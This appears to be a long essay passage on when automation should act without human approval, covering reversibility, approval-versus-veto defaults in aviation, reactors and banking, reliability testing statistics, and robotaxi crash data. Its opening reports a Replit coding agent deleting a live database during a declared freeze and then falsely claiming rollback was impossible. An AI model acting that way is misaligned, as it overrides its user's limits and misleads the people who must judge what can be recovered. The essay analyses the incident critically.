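In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing an AI coding agent from Replit. Although he had declared a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted a live database holding data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from his posts. According to further posts that LatestLY reproduced, the agent then claimed that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback worked.

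The Stack found that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. But the only person who could use it had at first believed the agent, and if he had kept believing it, u would have been zero. Users need to learn what they can undo from something other than the system that made the error, such as a list of backups that the agent can't edit. The documented rollback also discarded every change made after the checkpoint, including the user's own, so K grows with each hour of work that follows the error.

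Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones and improve its rollback, according to SFist (2025). Ghanem concludes from the incident that the boundary that mattered was reversibility, not the instruction the agent had received. He is right that the freeze, which was only an instruction, failed, and that recovery from a stored copy limited the damage. But separating the databases keeps the agent away from live data, so there is nothing to undo. That is the better protection for data a business depends on.

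### How often agents act irreversibly

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) roughly estimates how common irreversible actions are. Anthropic had its model Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) by agents that customers had built on Claude. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.

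If the figure is about right, people could approve every irreversible action and see only eight requests per 1,000 calls, which would avoid much of the fatigue that makes users click through prompts or turn them off. But an agent may make many calls in a single task. If irreversible calls occurred at random, about 55% of 100-call tasks would include at least one. These calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the true share should be lower.

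The estimate covers only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, when nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, a field where people can test and revert a lot of the work. Anthropic couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones. When its staff checked the labels, Claude had sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when there was none, so 73% is best read as an upper bound. A label on a single call also can't show whether anyone would have noticed a mistake in time. For example, a wrong figure in a spreadsheet is easy to correct at first, but its effects are hard to undo after a company has used it to set next year's prices.

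### When cancelling the decision wasn't enough

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of the criterion because its decisions were, in principle, easy to reverse. It used averaged income data from the tax office to calculate how much welfare people should have received each fortnight. For anyone who worked irregular hours, this could produce a debt they didn't owe. The government could cancel these debts and refund the money, and eventually did.

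The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government still kept raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019, and in 2020 it reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging.

People had found the error much earlier, one case at a time. Community Legal Centres Australia, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, notes that numerous tribunal decisions had struck down the use of averaging while the scheme continued. According to the inquiry, as quoted in AAP's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*, deaths may have led to internal reviews of the particular cases, but did not lead to a systemic review of the debts. An appeal can reverse one decision without stopping the process that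 produced it. When a system makes the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times, the delay that matters is the time until someone with the power to stop the process does so.

A further settlement of A$475 million in September 2025 brought the cost of the repair to about A$2.4 billion, including A$1.76 billion in cancelled and refunded debts, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. The government had promoted the scheme, which affected more than 440,000 people, as a way to recover A$1.7 billion.

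Refunds didn't undo all the harm. BBC's *Robodebt* describes how some people had taken out loans or sold their cars to pay. The inquiry linked at least three suicides to the scheme. Felicity Button, one of the victims, spoke of bankruptcies, divorces and the loss of family members, and said "we can never compensate for that".

K has to include the harm people suffer before an error is corrected. An agency that counted only the administrative cost of cancelling a debt would have concluded that false debts cost almost nothing, as long as it eventually cancelled them all. Some of the harm also has no sensible price. Sunstein makes a similar point about extinct species: people who call such a loss irreversible often mean that they don't value what is gone on the same scale as money, so no payment can replace it. When an error can do this kind of harm, a high u is a poor reason to act first.

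For benefit decisions, this suggests limiting full automation to the steps before the agency demands money. The agency can safely automate comparing records, because a discrepancy in its own files harms nobody yet. Before it sends a demand, it should have evidence such as payslips.

### Small acts that add up

Acts that are each reversible in every sense can still add up to a lasting change. Greenhouse gas emissions are the standard example. One day's emissions from one factory make no noticeable difference, but some of these gases stay in the air for centuries, so their concentration can keep rising even while yearly emissions fall.

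Actions that are easy to reverse one at a time can together become hard to reverse. At the bank, a customer whose card the software wrongly blocks three times in a month may leave, even if clerks lifted each block within minutes. If a lifted block costs €50 and a lost customer €2,000, applying the undo formula to each block gives a total of €150, but the real loss if the customer leaves is €2,150. An agent's edits to a program can also build up. Today's edit is easy to revert, but once 400 later edits depend on it, reverting it means redoing them. Anthropic's 0.8% leaves out this kind of irreversibility because the company could examine the calls only in isolation.

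The remedy is to set some limits on totals. The bank can let software block a customer's card twice a month and require a clerk to approve the third block. It can also check each quarter how many customers closed their accounts after a block, which reviews of single cases would not reveal.

Automation can also become hard to reverse through the loss of skilled staff. The bank can switch the software off and hand payments back to clerks now, but after a few years it may have no clerks left who can judge payments without help, and hiring and training a new fraud team would take many months. It should therefore decide whether to keep some of its clerks practised at judging payments as carefully as it would decide on an irreversible action.

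## When time is short, should automation act unless a human vetoes it?

At night, a bank may have a single clerk on duty when its software flags a large transfer. The bank has to decide in advance whether the transfer goes through if she doesn't answer in time. If the software needs her approval, it does nothing without an answer, whereas if she only has a veto, it acts. The choice between approval and veto matters most when the time to decide is so short that people often fail to answer.

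### How much time a person needs

A person has to notice an alert, understand it, decide what to do and act. The action then needs time to take effect, so a pilot who pulls up one second before reaching a mountain is probably too late. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) gives the last three time windows below, and the first comes from Inagaki's earlier work on take-offs.

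| Situation | Time available |
|---|---|
| Engine failure during take-off | 1 to 2 seconds to notice, understand, decide and start to slow down |
| Collision warning in a car | A few seconds before the collision |
| TCAS instruction to climb or descend | 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, with 5 seconds to respond |
| Ground proximity warning in an airliner | 20 to 30 seconds before the aircraft could hit the ground |

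Training affects how well people use this time. Airline pilots practise their responses, but most drivers never do, and drivers also get less warning.

To judge whether a window is long enough, designers need to know s, the share of cases in which the person gives the right answer in time. The average response time is a poor guide, because a clerk who needs four minutes on average will still run out of time on many of her harder cases if the window is five minutes. Designers can easily overestimate s, as Boeing did when it assumed that 737 MAX pilots would correct a flight control fault within seconds.

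### Which default silence should have

Let π be the probability that an alarm is true. If nobody acts on a true alarm, the loss is L, and if the software acts on a false one, the loss is W. Suppose that the person either gives the right answer in time, which avoids both losses, or says nothing. The expected losses per alarm are then

approval: (1 − s)·π·L

veto: (1 − s)·(1 − π)·W

A veto is better when π·L is greater than (1 − π)·W, which is the same as

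π > W / (L + W)

The factor 1 − s appears in both losses and cancels out. The clerk's reliability therefore affects how much the bank stands to lose from a bad default, but not which default is better. If the clerk doesn't respond, the bank should do what it would choose to do if it had no clerk.

Two cases at the bank have opposite answers. In the first, the software flags a €50,000 business transfer to be held for an hour. Only one such alarm in ten is correct, but the money is lost if a fraudulent transfer goes through, while a wrong hold costs €200. In the second, the software flags a company's account to be frozen over a weekend. This alarm is correct 60% of the time, and leaving a fraudster's account open costs €5,000. A wrong freeze costs €20,000 because the company can't pay its staff.

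| Case | Veto is better if π is above | Actual π | s | Loss with approval | Loss with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a transfer | 0.4% | 10% | 70% | €1,500 | €54 |
| Hold a transfer | 0.4% | 10% | 90% | €500 | €18 |
| Freeze an account | 80% | 60% | 70% | €900 | €2,400 |
| Freeze an account | 80% | 60% | 90% | €300 | €800 |

So the software should hold the transfer unless the clerk objects, even though that alarm is probably false. It should freeze the account only after she approves, even though that alarm is probably true. Adding a second clerk who raised s from 70% to 90% would cut every loss by two thirds but wouldn't change either choice.

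The derivation leaves out clerks who give a wrong answer in time. If they would give the same answers under either default, their errors do the same harm under both and don't affect the comparison. The derivation also ignores any harm that occurs during the veto period.

The assumption that s is the same for both designs is more doubtful. If a countdown on the screen makes clerks answer 95% of proposed freezes correctly, compared with 70% when the software just waits, the veto costs €400 per alarm and approval costs €900, so the veto becomes the better choice. In the 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, people with a veto checked more, but differences in time pressure and practice could explain that. If the estimated costs of the two designs are close, a bank should measure s under both.

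Finally, the derivation assumes that people are equally likely to stay silent whether the alarm is true or false. This is badly wrong when a pilot has lost consciousness, and the most successful system of this kind depends on that exception.

### An engine failure on the runway

If an engine fails during take-off, the best default changes within seconds. The pilot must either abort the take-off or continue it and then make an emergency landing. The standard rule uses V1, the take-off decision speed, which is the highest speed at which the pilot can start slowing the aircraft and still stop safely. The pilot should abort below V1 and continue from V1 onwards. V1 depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway length and the conditions that day.

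The rule is simple, but applying it in one or two seconds isn't. The sensor can give a false alert. A burst tyre or a bird strike can cause symptoms similar to those of an engine failure, so the pilot may misread the situation or hesitate. Inagaki built a probability model that includes all of these possibilities and assigns costs to wrong and late decisions. He calculated the expected loss after an alert and concluded that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority:

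- Far below V1, the pilot should have it.
- Almost at V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate because she can't tell whether the engine has failed.
- At speeds in between, the answer depends on the circumstances.

Hesitating at low speed does little harm because most of the runway is still ahead, and the pilot may know something that the sensor does not measure. Close to V1, every moment of hesitation uses up runway that the aircraft needs to stop. If the pilot does nothing, the aircraft keeps accelerating, which is the correct outcome only after V1.

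Inagaki proved these results for his model, so they depend on its assumptions. They are a strong objection to the principle that a human must have final authority in every situation, because one plausible exception is enough to refute it. To decide at what speed authority should pass to the computer, a designer also needs real false alarm rates, data on how often pilots hesitate, and estimates of the harm from an overrun and from continuing on one engine.

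Inagaki also asked whether a better display would let the pilot keep authority throughout. Modern cockpits show the message "Engine failure", which means "abort" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. In a paper on the same model, Inagaki concluded that such conventional warnings are not effective at reducing accidents from aborted take-offs, and he proposed showing "Go" or "Abort" instead. In later experiments with Takae and Moray, however, people decided less accurately with better displays alone than when authority could pass to the computer. A designer should therefore improve the message first, which helps however authority is divided, but can't count on it to replace automatic action.

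In *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) extended the argument to driving, using probability theory to show that a car sometimes needs to take over on its own initiative because drivers have limited abilities. To do so, the car has to interpret both the traffic and the driver's behaviour, which is harder than comparing an aircraft's speed with V1, since a driver who hasn't braked may be asleep or about to change lanes. They also stressed that authority and responsibility are connected, so a carmaker that gives the car more authority has to settle who is responsible for what the car does.

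### Authority that shifts with the situation

Inagaki calls the general idea "situation-adaptive autonomy". A system can shift authority when a defined event occurs, such as an engine alert near V1, or when measurements suggest that the person is overloaded. Events are easier to use because the system only has to detect them. Measurements such as heart rate or pupil size can account for differences between people, but they may react to small fluctuations. Measured performance may drop only after the person has needed help for some time.

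The warship defence system Aegis has several modes that use events in this way. In one, operators control everything. In another, the system prepares the weapon automatically, but a person has to press the fire button. A fully automatic mode defends the ship without human action when an attack leaves too little time for a person to complete the steps.

People can also ask for the automation themselves, but William Rouse, an early researcher in this field, pointed out in 1988 that they have the least attention to spare for asking when they most need the help. Laboratory results are mixed. In one experiment, people managed resources more efficiently when they chose when to switch on the automation, and in another, automatic switching had a slight disadvantage. But automatic switching worked better when workload could change abruptly, and tired people were less likely to turn the automation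 on even when they were supposed to. These results favour automatic switching for sudden emergencies and human choice for ordinary work.

Shifting authority has its own dangers, because people do worse when control passes back and forth too quickly, and they may not know who has it. In 1994, an Airbus approaching Nagoya crashed after its pilot accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. The autopilot commanded a climb while the pilot tried to descend, and each counteracted the other until the aircraft stalled. To reduce such surprises, Inagaki and colleagues proposed a level 6.5, at which the computer announces an action and immediately carries it out. The person has no time to veto the action but at least knows why the aircraft has begun to move.

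Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, studied people's trust in automation that can act without letting them intervene. Trust did not fall when the automation was completely reliable, but it tended to fall when the automation was highly reliable and still made some errors. Trust also fell when people disagreed with the automation and it was right. Real systems make errors, so users may switch a system off if they can, even when it prevents more harm than it causes.

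### Fighters that pull up by themselves

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service on U.S. Air Force F-16s since 2014, takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. Pilots may fail to pull up because they have fainted in a hard turn, lost their bearings or concentrated too long on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

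Older systems only warned the pilot, which doesn't help pilots who are unconscious. For them, s is zero however long the window is, so a system that waited for approval would not act when they needed it to.

Auto GCAS pulls up at the last instant, partly because pilots would not tolerate an earlier pull-up. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' three principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots can turn the system off, and they would soon do so if it interrupted them in combat. The first principle sometimes requires the system to do nothing. For example, according to the FAA VAIL project, it disables itself when it can't verify its orientation sensors, because a pull-up in the wrong direction could fly the aircraft into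 the ground.

To find out how long the system should wait before taking over, the developers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The developers used the results to set a "nuisance budget", the time within which the system has to act. It starts when pilots no longer consider a recovery premature and ends at the last moment when the aircraft's best pull-up would just clear the ground.

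Waiting also makes the alarm more likely to be correct. Suppose that in 5% of steep dives the pilot has fainted or become disoriented, and that in the rest she is in full control. Early in the dive, nobody has pulled up, so π is 5%. By the last moment, 999 in 1,000 of the pilots in control have pulled up. Among the aircraft still diving, the share whose pilots need help is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001), or about 98%. A test pilot who worked on the system told Aviation Today (2018) that a pilot who was conscious and knew where the ground was would have reacted by then.

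Inagaki described Auto GCAS as level 4 until the computer takes over and level 6 afterwards, because it warns the pilot and takes over only if she doesn't respond. One could also defend level 7, since an unconscious pilot can't veto anything and learns about the pull-up when she wakes up. If the pilot is conscious, two arrows on her display move together to alert her as the aircraft nears the point of recovery, and she can override the system.

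Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s by the latest count. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave these figures when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, perhaps because the page is older. Lockheed Martin and the laboratory both helped to develop the system, so neither is neutral, but it is hard to exaggerate a case in which an unconscious pilot's aircraft pulls itself out of a dive. The count doesn't show what share of ground collisions the system prevents, and the often quoted figure of 98% is a design goal based on past accidents.

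The system's success could also encourage pilots to take more risks. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who believes it will always save her might fly more aggressively, and might use the arrows to see how close she is to the limit. Their 15 test pilots named the lack of false alarms as the main reason they trusted the system. But test pilots know the system unusually well, so ordinary squadrons may trust it too little or too much.

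### Why light aircraft and airliners are different

The same idea works less well in aircraft that regularly fly close to the ground on purpose. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) evaluated a version that NASA designed and tuned for light aircraft. In more than 60,000 simulated situations, it prevented 98.5% of crashes, which is about the target for the fighter version. But when the researchers ran it on recorded data from more than 8,000 real flights, it activated unnecessarily in over 30% of them, mostly around airports.

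Suppose that one flight in 100,000 would hit the ground without automatic action, and that 30,000 of the others each have one unneeded activation. If a crash costs €10 million, automatic action is worthwhile only if each unneeded activation costs less than about €333. A sudden pull-up near a busy runway could easily cost more, since it might itself cause an accident. The remedy is better tuning to reduce unneeded activations. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports few unwanted activations in a flight test with a related NASA system, but the test covered only 53 flights.

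An engineer named Bateman told the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) about an automatic recovery system for airliners that would wait at least six to nine seconds after the "pull up" alarm before acting. He expected that it would need an off switch and that pilots would distrust it. Ten years later, Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today that they had no near-term plans for such a system.

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, leaves the manoeuvre to the pilots because it sometimes gives unnecessary instructions, and two trained pilots with at least 15 seconds can usually respond. But they can respond wrongly. In July 2002, TCAS told one of two aircraft on a collision course over southern Germany to climb and the other to descend. The crew told to climb descended instead, and the aircraft collided. Because TCAS coordinates its instructions to both aircraft, ignoring one is far more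 dangerous than ignoring ordinary advice. Airbus has since introduced an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre unless the pilots disconnect it, which replaces pilot approval with a pilot veto.

### Reactors that shut themselves down

The automatic reactor shutdown in the 2000 paper is the clearest case for acting without waiting for a human. Shutting down on a false alarm loses some electricity, while failing to shut down when needed could cause a disaster. If the lost electricity costs €1 million and the disaster €100 billion, automatic shutdown is worthwhile even if only one alarm in 100,000 is true. Designers still try to avoid false alarms, typically by requiring at least two independent sensors to agree.

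Unlike an aircraft in flight, a reactor is also safer when shut down. Operators then have more time to think, although they must keep cooling the fuel. The default can also differ between stopping and restarting, so that the machine may stop the reactor without permission but only people may restart it. A bank can likewise let software pause outgoing transfers but require a clerk to resume them.

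A human veto can make things worse if the person misunderstands the situation. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators wrongly believed that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling water that had started automatically, and part of the core melted. Designers of fast safety systems should therefore ask how often people would stop correct actions as well as wrong ones.

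### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air defence system shows what can happen when false alarms are common and wrong actions are irreversible. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a U.S. Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, whose findings Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the system had classified the aircraft as a missile heading for the battery. The Tornado did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

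The inquiry criticised the system's broad criteria for recognising such missiles and the crew's training, which had focused on general threats rather than spotting false alarms. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so the soldiers had a poor view of the wider situation. Less than two weeks after the incident, a Patriot missile shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

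In 2005, a U.S. Defense Science Board task force described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software, a design meant for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, there were roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If the system recognised every missile and mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, there would be four false alarms for each true one, so π would be 20%. If losing an aircraft is as bad as letting a missile through, the system should fire by default only when π is above 50%. The same design could have been right in a war with many missiles and few friendly aircraft.

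The task force recommended more human involvement and control. But a different default would not have saved the Tornado, because the soldiers made a wrong decision rather than failing to make one. They saw the computer's mistaken classification, and a minute was too short to find better evidence without good communications. They needed a reliable way to identify friendly aircraft and practice at recognising false alarms.

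### When a veto is real

A veto gives a person control only if she has a reasonable chance to use it, which depends as much on the number of alerts as on the length of the window. Suppose a bank clerk has ten minutes to stop a proposed freeze and needs four minutes to review each case. If six proposals arrive together, she can review only two in time, and the other four freezes take effect unreviewed. The bank could limit how many countdowns run at once, but the remaining proposals would then have to wait, so it should do this only where waiting is the better default.

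The clerk also needs to see what the software will do, when, and on what evidence. If an alert reads only "Unusual activity", she has to work out what it means, as the pilot did with "Engine failure". She can see what to check if it reads "Account freezes at 14:10: new device, three transfers to one recipient". If she has only the evidence the software used, as at the Patriot battery, more time may not help her much.

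There is some evidence about where a veto works best, but only from a simulation. Inagaki describes how he, Furukawa and Niwa (2001) simulated the seven-step emergency procedure for a burst steam generator tube in a nuclear plant. They ran the simulation many times with automation at levels 5, 6 and 7, varying the reliability of both the operators and the automation. Level 6, which gives the operator a veto, had the shortest expected completion time. Level 7, at which the computer acts and then informs the operator, gave the best result for mental workload.

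The choice therefore depends on whether time or the operator's attention is scarcer. An operator with nothing else to do could use level 6, while one with five other alarms might do better with level 7. Level 7 was slower even though it doesn't wait for the operator, and Inagaki doesn't explain why. The operators were also simulated, so the result is a hypothesis to test on real people.

When there is too little time for a veto, people can still decide in advance what the automation may do. Inagaki suggests that operators approve certain life-saving automatic actions beforehand, and defenders of computer networks set limits on what software may do during an attack. Such a system belongs at level 7 or above, whatever its designers call it. An organisation that describes a two-second countdown as human control is likely to blame a person for errors they could not have stopped.

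The bank can test whether the clerk's veto works by planting errors, as it would for approvals, and measuring the share she stops before the time runs out. It should do this at busy hours as well as quiet ones. If she stops 60% on a quiet morning and 5% on a Friday afternoon, the software is practically acting alone on Friday afternoons, and the bank should ask whether it would have allowed that.

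## How much testing justifies a reliability claim?

The calculations so far have treated the software's error rate as known, but the bank has to estimate it from a sample of cases. A small sample can show that the software is bad, but showing that serious errors are rare takes a very large one.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose auditors check n automatic blocks and find none wrong. If every block has the same probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%, which is approximately

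3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 1,000 clean blocks support only the claim that fewer than 0.3% are wrong. The software may be much better than that, but software that is wrong once in 400 blocks would still have about an 8% chance of passing the same test.

The "95%" means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be at most 5%, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the software is good enough, because that probability also depends on what the bank had reason to believe before the test.

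Every error that the auditors find increases the sample they need:

| Errors found | 95% upper bound | Cases needed to support "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 4,700 |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 7,800 |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 10,500 |

The bound has to be lower when errors cost more, and the number of clean cases needed rises in proportion. In the earlier break-even example, a clerk's approval was worth its cost only if more than about 2% of proposals were wrong, so 150 clean cases would justify dropping it. If a wrong block costs €5,000 instead of €500, the threshold falls to 0.2% and the bank needs 1,500 clean cases.

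The formula also counts only the errors that auditors recognise. If they spot 60% of wrong blocks, 1,000 apparently clean cases support a bound of 0.5%. The cases may also not be independent. If the 1,000 blocks concern only 50 customers, the bank may learn little more from them than from 50 separate cases. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for this with a model in which a failure can change the probability that the next run fails. Even a large sample of independent cases supports a reliability claim only for conditions like those of the test.

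### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that this is not an absurd requirement. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the 3/n rule, supporting the claim would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

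Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with prior beliefs, don't remove the need for long tests. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees software run for some time without failing should give it an even chance of running that long again without failing. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore takes a billion hours of failure-free testing.

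Testing many copies of a system at once saves time, but not enough to make very low failure rates practical to verify. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear.

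One way to estimate reliability is to fix each fault as it appears and project the improvement forward. In an experiment Littlewood and Strigini use as an example, removing six bugs from a program cut its failure probability from 98% to 0.08% per input. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear. Common faults appear first, so the remaining ones take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the old version's record doesn't automatically apply to the new one.

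The other shortcut is redundancy, where, for example, three teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than independence would predict. Inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others, just as some genuine payments look like fraud to both software and clerks.

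Testing can't easily rule out such shared failures. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

These arguments are strongest for systems such as flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, a system that makes one decision a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each needs only 1.3 years of testing. Computers have also become much faster. Revisiting their own earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that engineers can now simulate very long tests, but the main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and scores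 the answers correctly. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on the reliability people can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

### Evidence from outside the tests

Engineers can also support a reliability claim with evidence from how they built the software, such as a simple design, developers with a good record, or a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification.

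Such evidence usually helps less than its supporters hope. Suppose a development method has produced ten systems, all of which met their targets. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, assuming no prior knowledge, gives the next system an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its targets, which is far too low when failure would be a disaster. A proof can contain mistakes, and even a correct one applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may leave out whatever causes the accident. For example, bank software that provably follows its rules will still block the wrong customers if the rules are wrong.

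"Conservative Bayesian inference" combines this evidence with test results. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which engineers can rarely justify. They may be able to defend a single statement, for example that they are 80% confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes how the method uses, of all the sets of prior probabilities that fit this statement, the one that leads to the most cautious conclusion.

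Suppose the bank wants 95% confidence that fewer than one block in 10,000 is wrong. It needs 30,000 clean cases if it relies on tests alone. If it also uses the 80% statement, the most cautious assumption is that the other 20% of the probability lies just above one in 10,000, where inadequate software is hardest to tell from adequate software. The bank then needs about 15,700 clean cases. It needs about 7,500 if its engineers can defend 90% confidence before testing, and none if they can defend 95%.

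With this method, much of the argument depends on the prior, so the bank should check what supports the 80% as carefully as it checks the test results. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the method could reduce the mileage needed to test self-driving cars to a feasible level, but only if confidence in the cars is already fairly high. It adds that the tests must use the same version of the software that the claim is about.

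### Granting authority in steps

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini suggested setting less strict requirements at the start of a system's working life. People would then have to decide openly how much risk to accept, instead of claiming more than the evidence supports.

The bank can use the 3/n rule to estimate how large each step can be. After 1,000 clean blocks, the error rate is probably below 0.3%, so another 1,000 should produce at most about three errors on average. If those are also clean, the bound on the error rate halves, and the bank can allow 2,000 more with the same limit on expected errors. It can keep doubling the total this way as long as every step is clean. At €500 per wrong block, the expected loss at each step should be at most about €1,500.

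This works for payment blocks because the bank can tolerate a few errors while it learns. If a single error could kill hundreds of people, the early steps have to limit the possible harm as well as the number of decisions, for example by keeping a person in control or using the system only where it can do little damage.

### What driverless miles show

Self-driving cars are a good test of these ideas because they have driven many millions of miles on public roads. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND asked how many miles such cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the U.S. traffic death rate has been about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At a rate of 1.1, a fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse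 than human drivers. If the fleet were actually 20% safer, it would have to drive about five billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing that it is any safer.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they take fewer miles to measure. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study by a team at the robotaxi company Waymo, covered 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. At intersections, crashes with other vehicles in which anyone reported an injury were 96% less frequent than for human drivers on similar roads (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Crashes with suspected serious injuries were also significantly less frequent overall.

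The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which U.S. insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh et al., 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, per mile, than human drivers in the same places. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Chance could plausibly move Waymo's rate between about 1.0 and 1.6, so the difference is far too large to be luck. IIHS also reports 81% fewer injury crashes.

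The results for single cities are less certain. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests this gap may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but Collision Repair Mag notes that the researchers had only about 555,000 miles of data there. At the average human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, so the Austin figure is nearly meaningless. The study left out motorways because Waymo didn't use them at the time.

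Part of the difference in injuries comes from empty cars rather than driving skill. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crash reports from all U.S. operators of automated driving systems and found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Among comparable crashes, people were hurt in 66% of those with human drivers and 28% of the driverless ones, but the driverless share rose to 44% when the car was carrying a passenger. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap in how often a crash causes injury, but they don't explain why Waymo has fewer crashes.

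Jang also found that towing, a common sign of a serious crash, is misleading for robotaxis, because companies tow cars that can't restart their automated driving even if the damage is slight. A company comparing its system with human drivers has to check that it counts the same kinds of events for both.

The mileage has grown since these studies. EVwire reports Waymo's own comparison for 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026, from which we can estimate the number of crashes. The last row applies the national death rate to the same distance.

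| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes causing injury | About 860 | About 155 |
| Crashes that set off an airbag | About 370 | About 67 |
| Crashes causing serious injury or death | About 48 | About 3 |
| Deaths | 2 to 3 | Too few expected for a comparison |

The fleet had three serious crashes, against 48 expected at the human benchmark rate, a large enough number for a comparison. By the earlier table, three crashes are compatible with a true average of up to 7.8, which would still be 84% below the human figure if the benchmark is right. Even zero deaths in 220 million miles would give an upper bound of about 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, the top of the human range. At more than four million miles a week, the fleet would reach the required 273 million miles within a few months, but a single death in a crash involving one of its cars would raise the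 requirement to about 430 million.

Fewer serious injuries are a good reason to expect fewer deaths, since the two often have the same causes. But a machine that rarely makes ordinary mistakes might still have an unusual fault that kills people. The national death rate also includes motorways and country roads, so a fair comparison would use the rate for the streets where the robotaxis drive.

### Average driver, best driver or fixed limit

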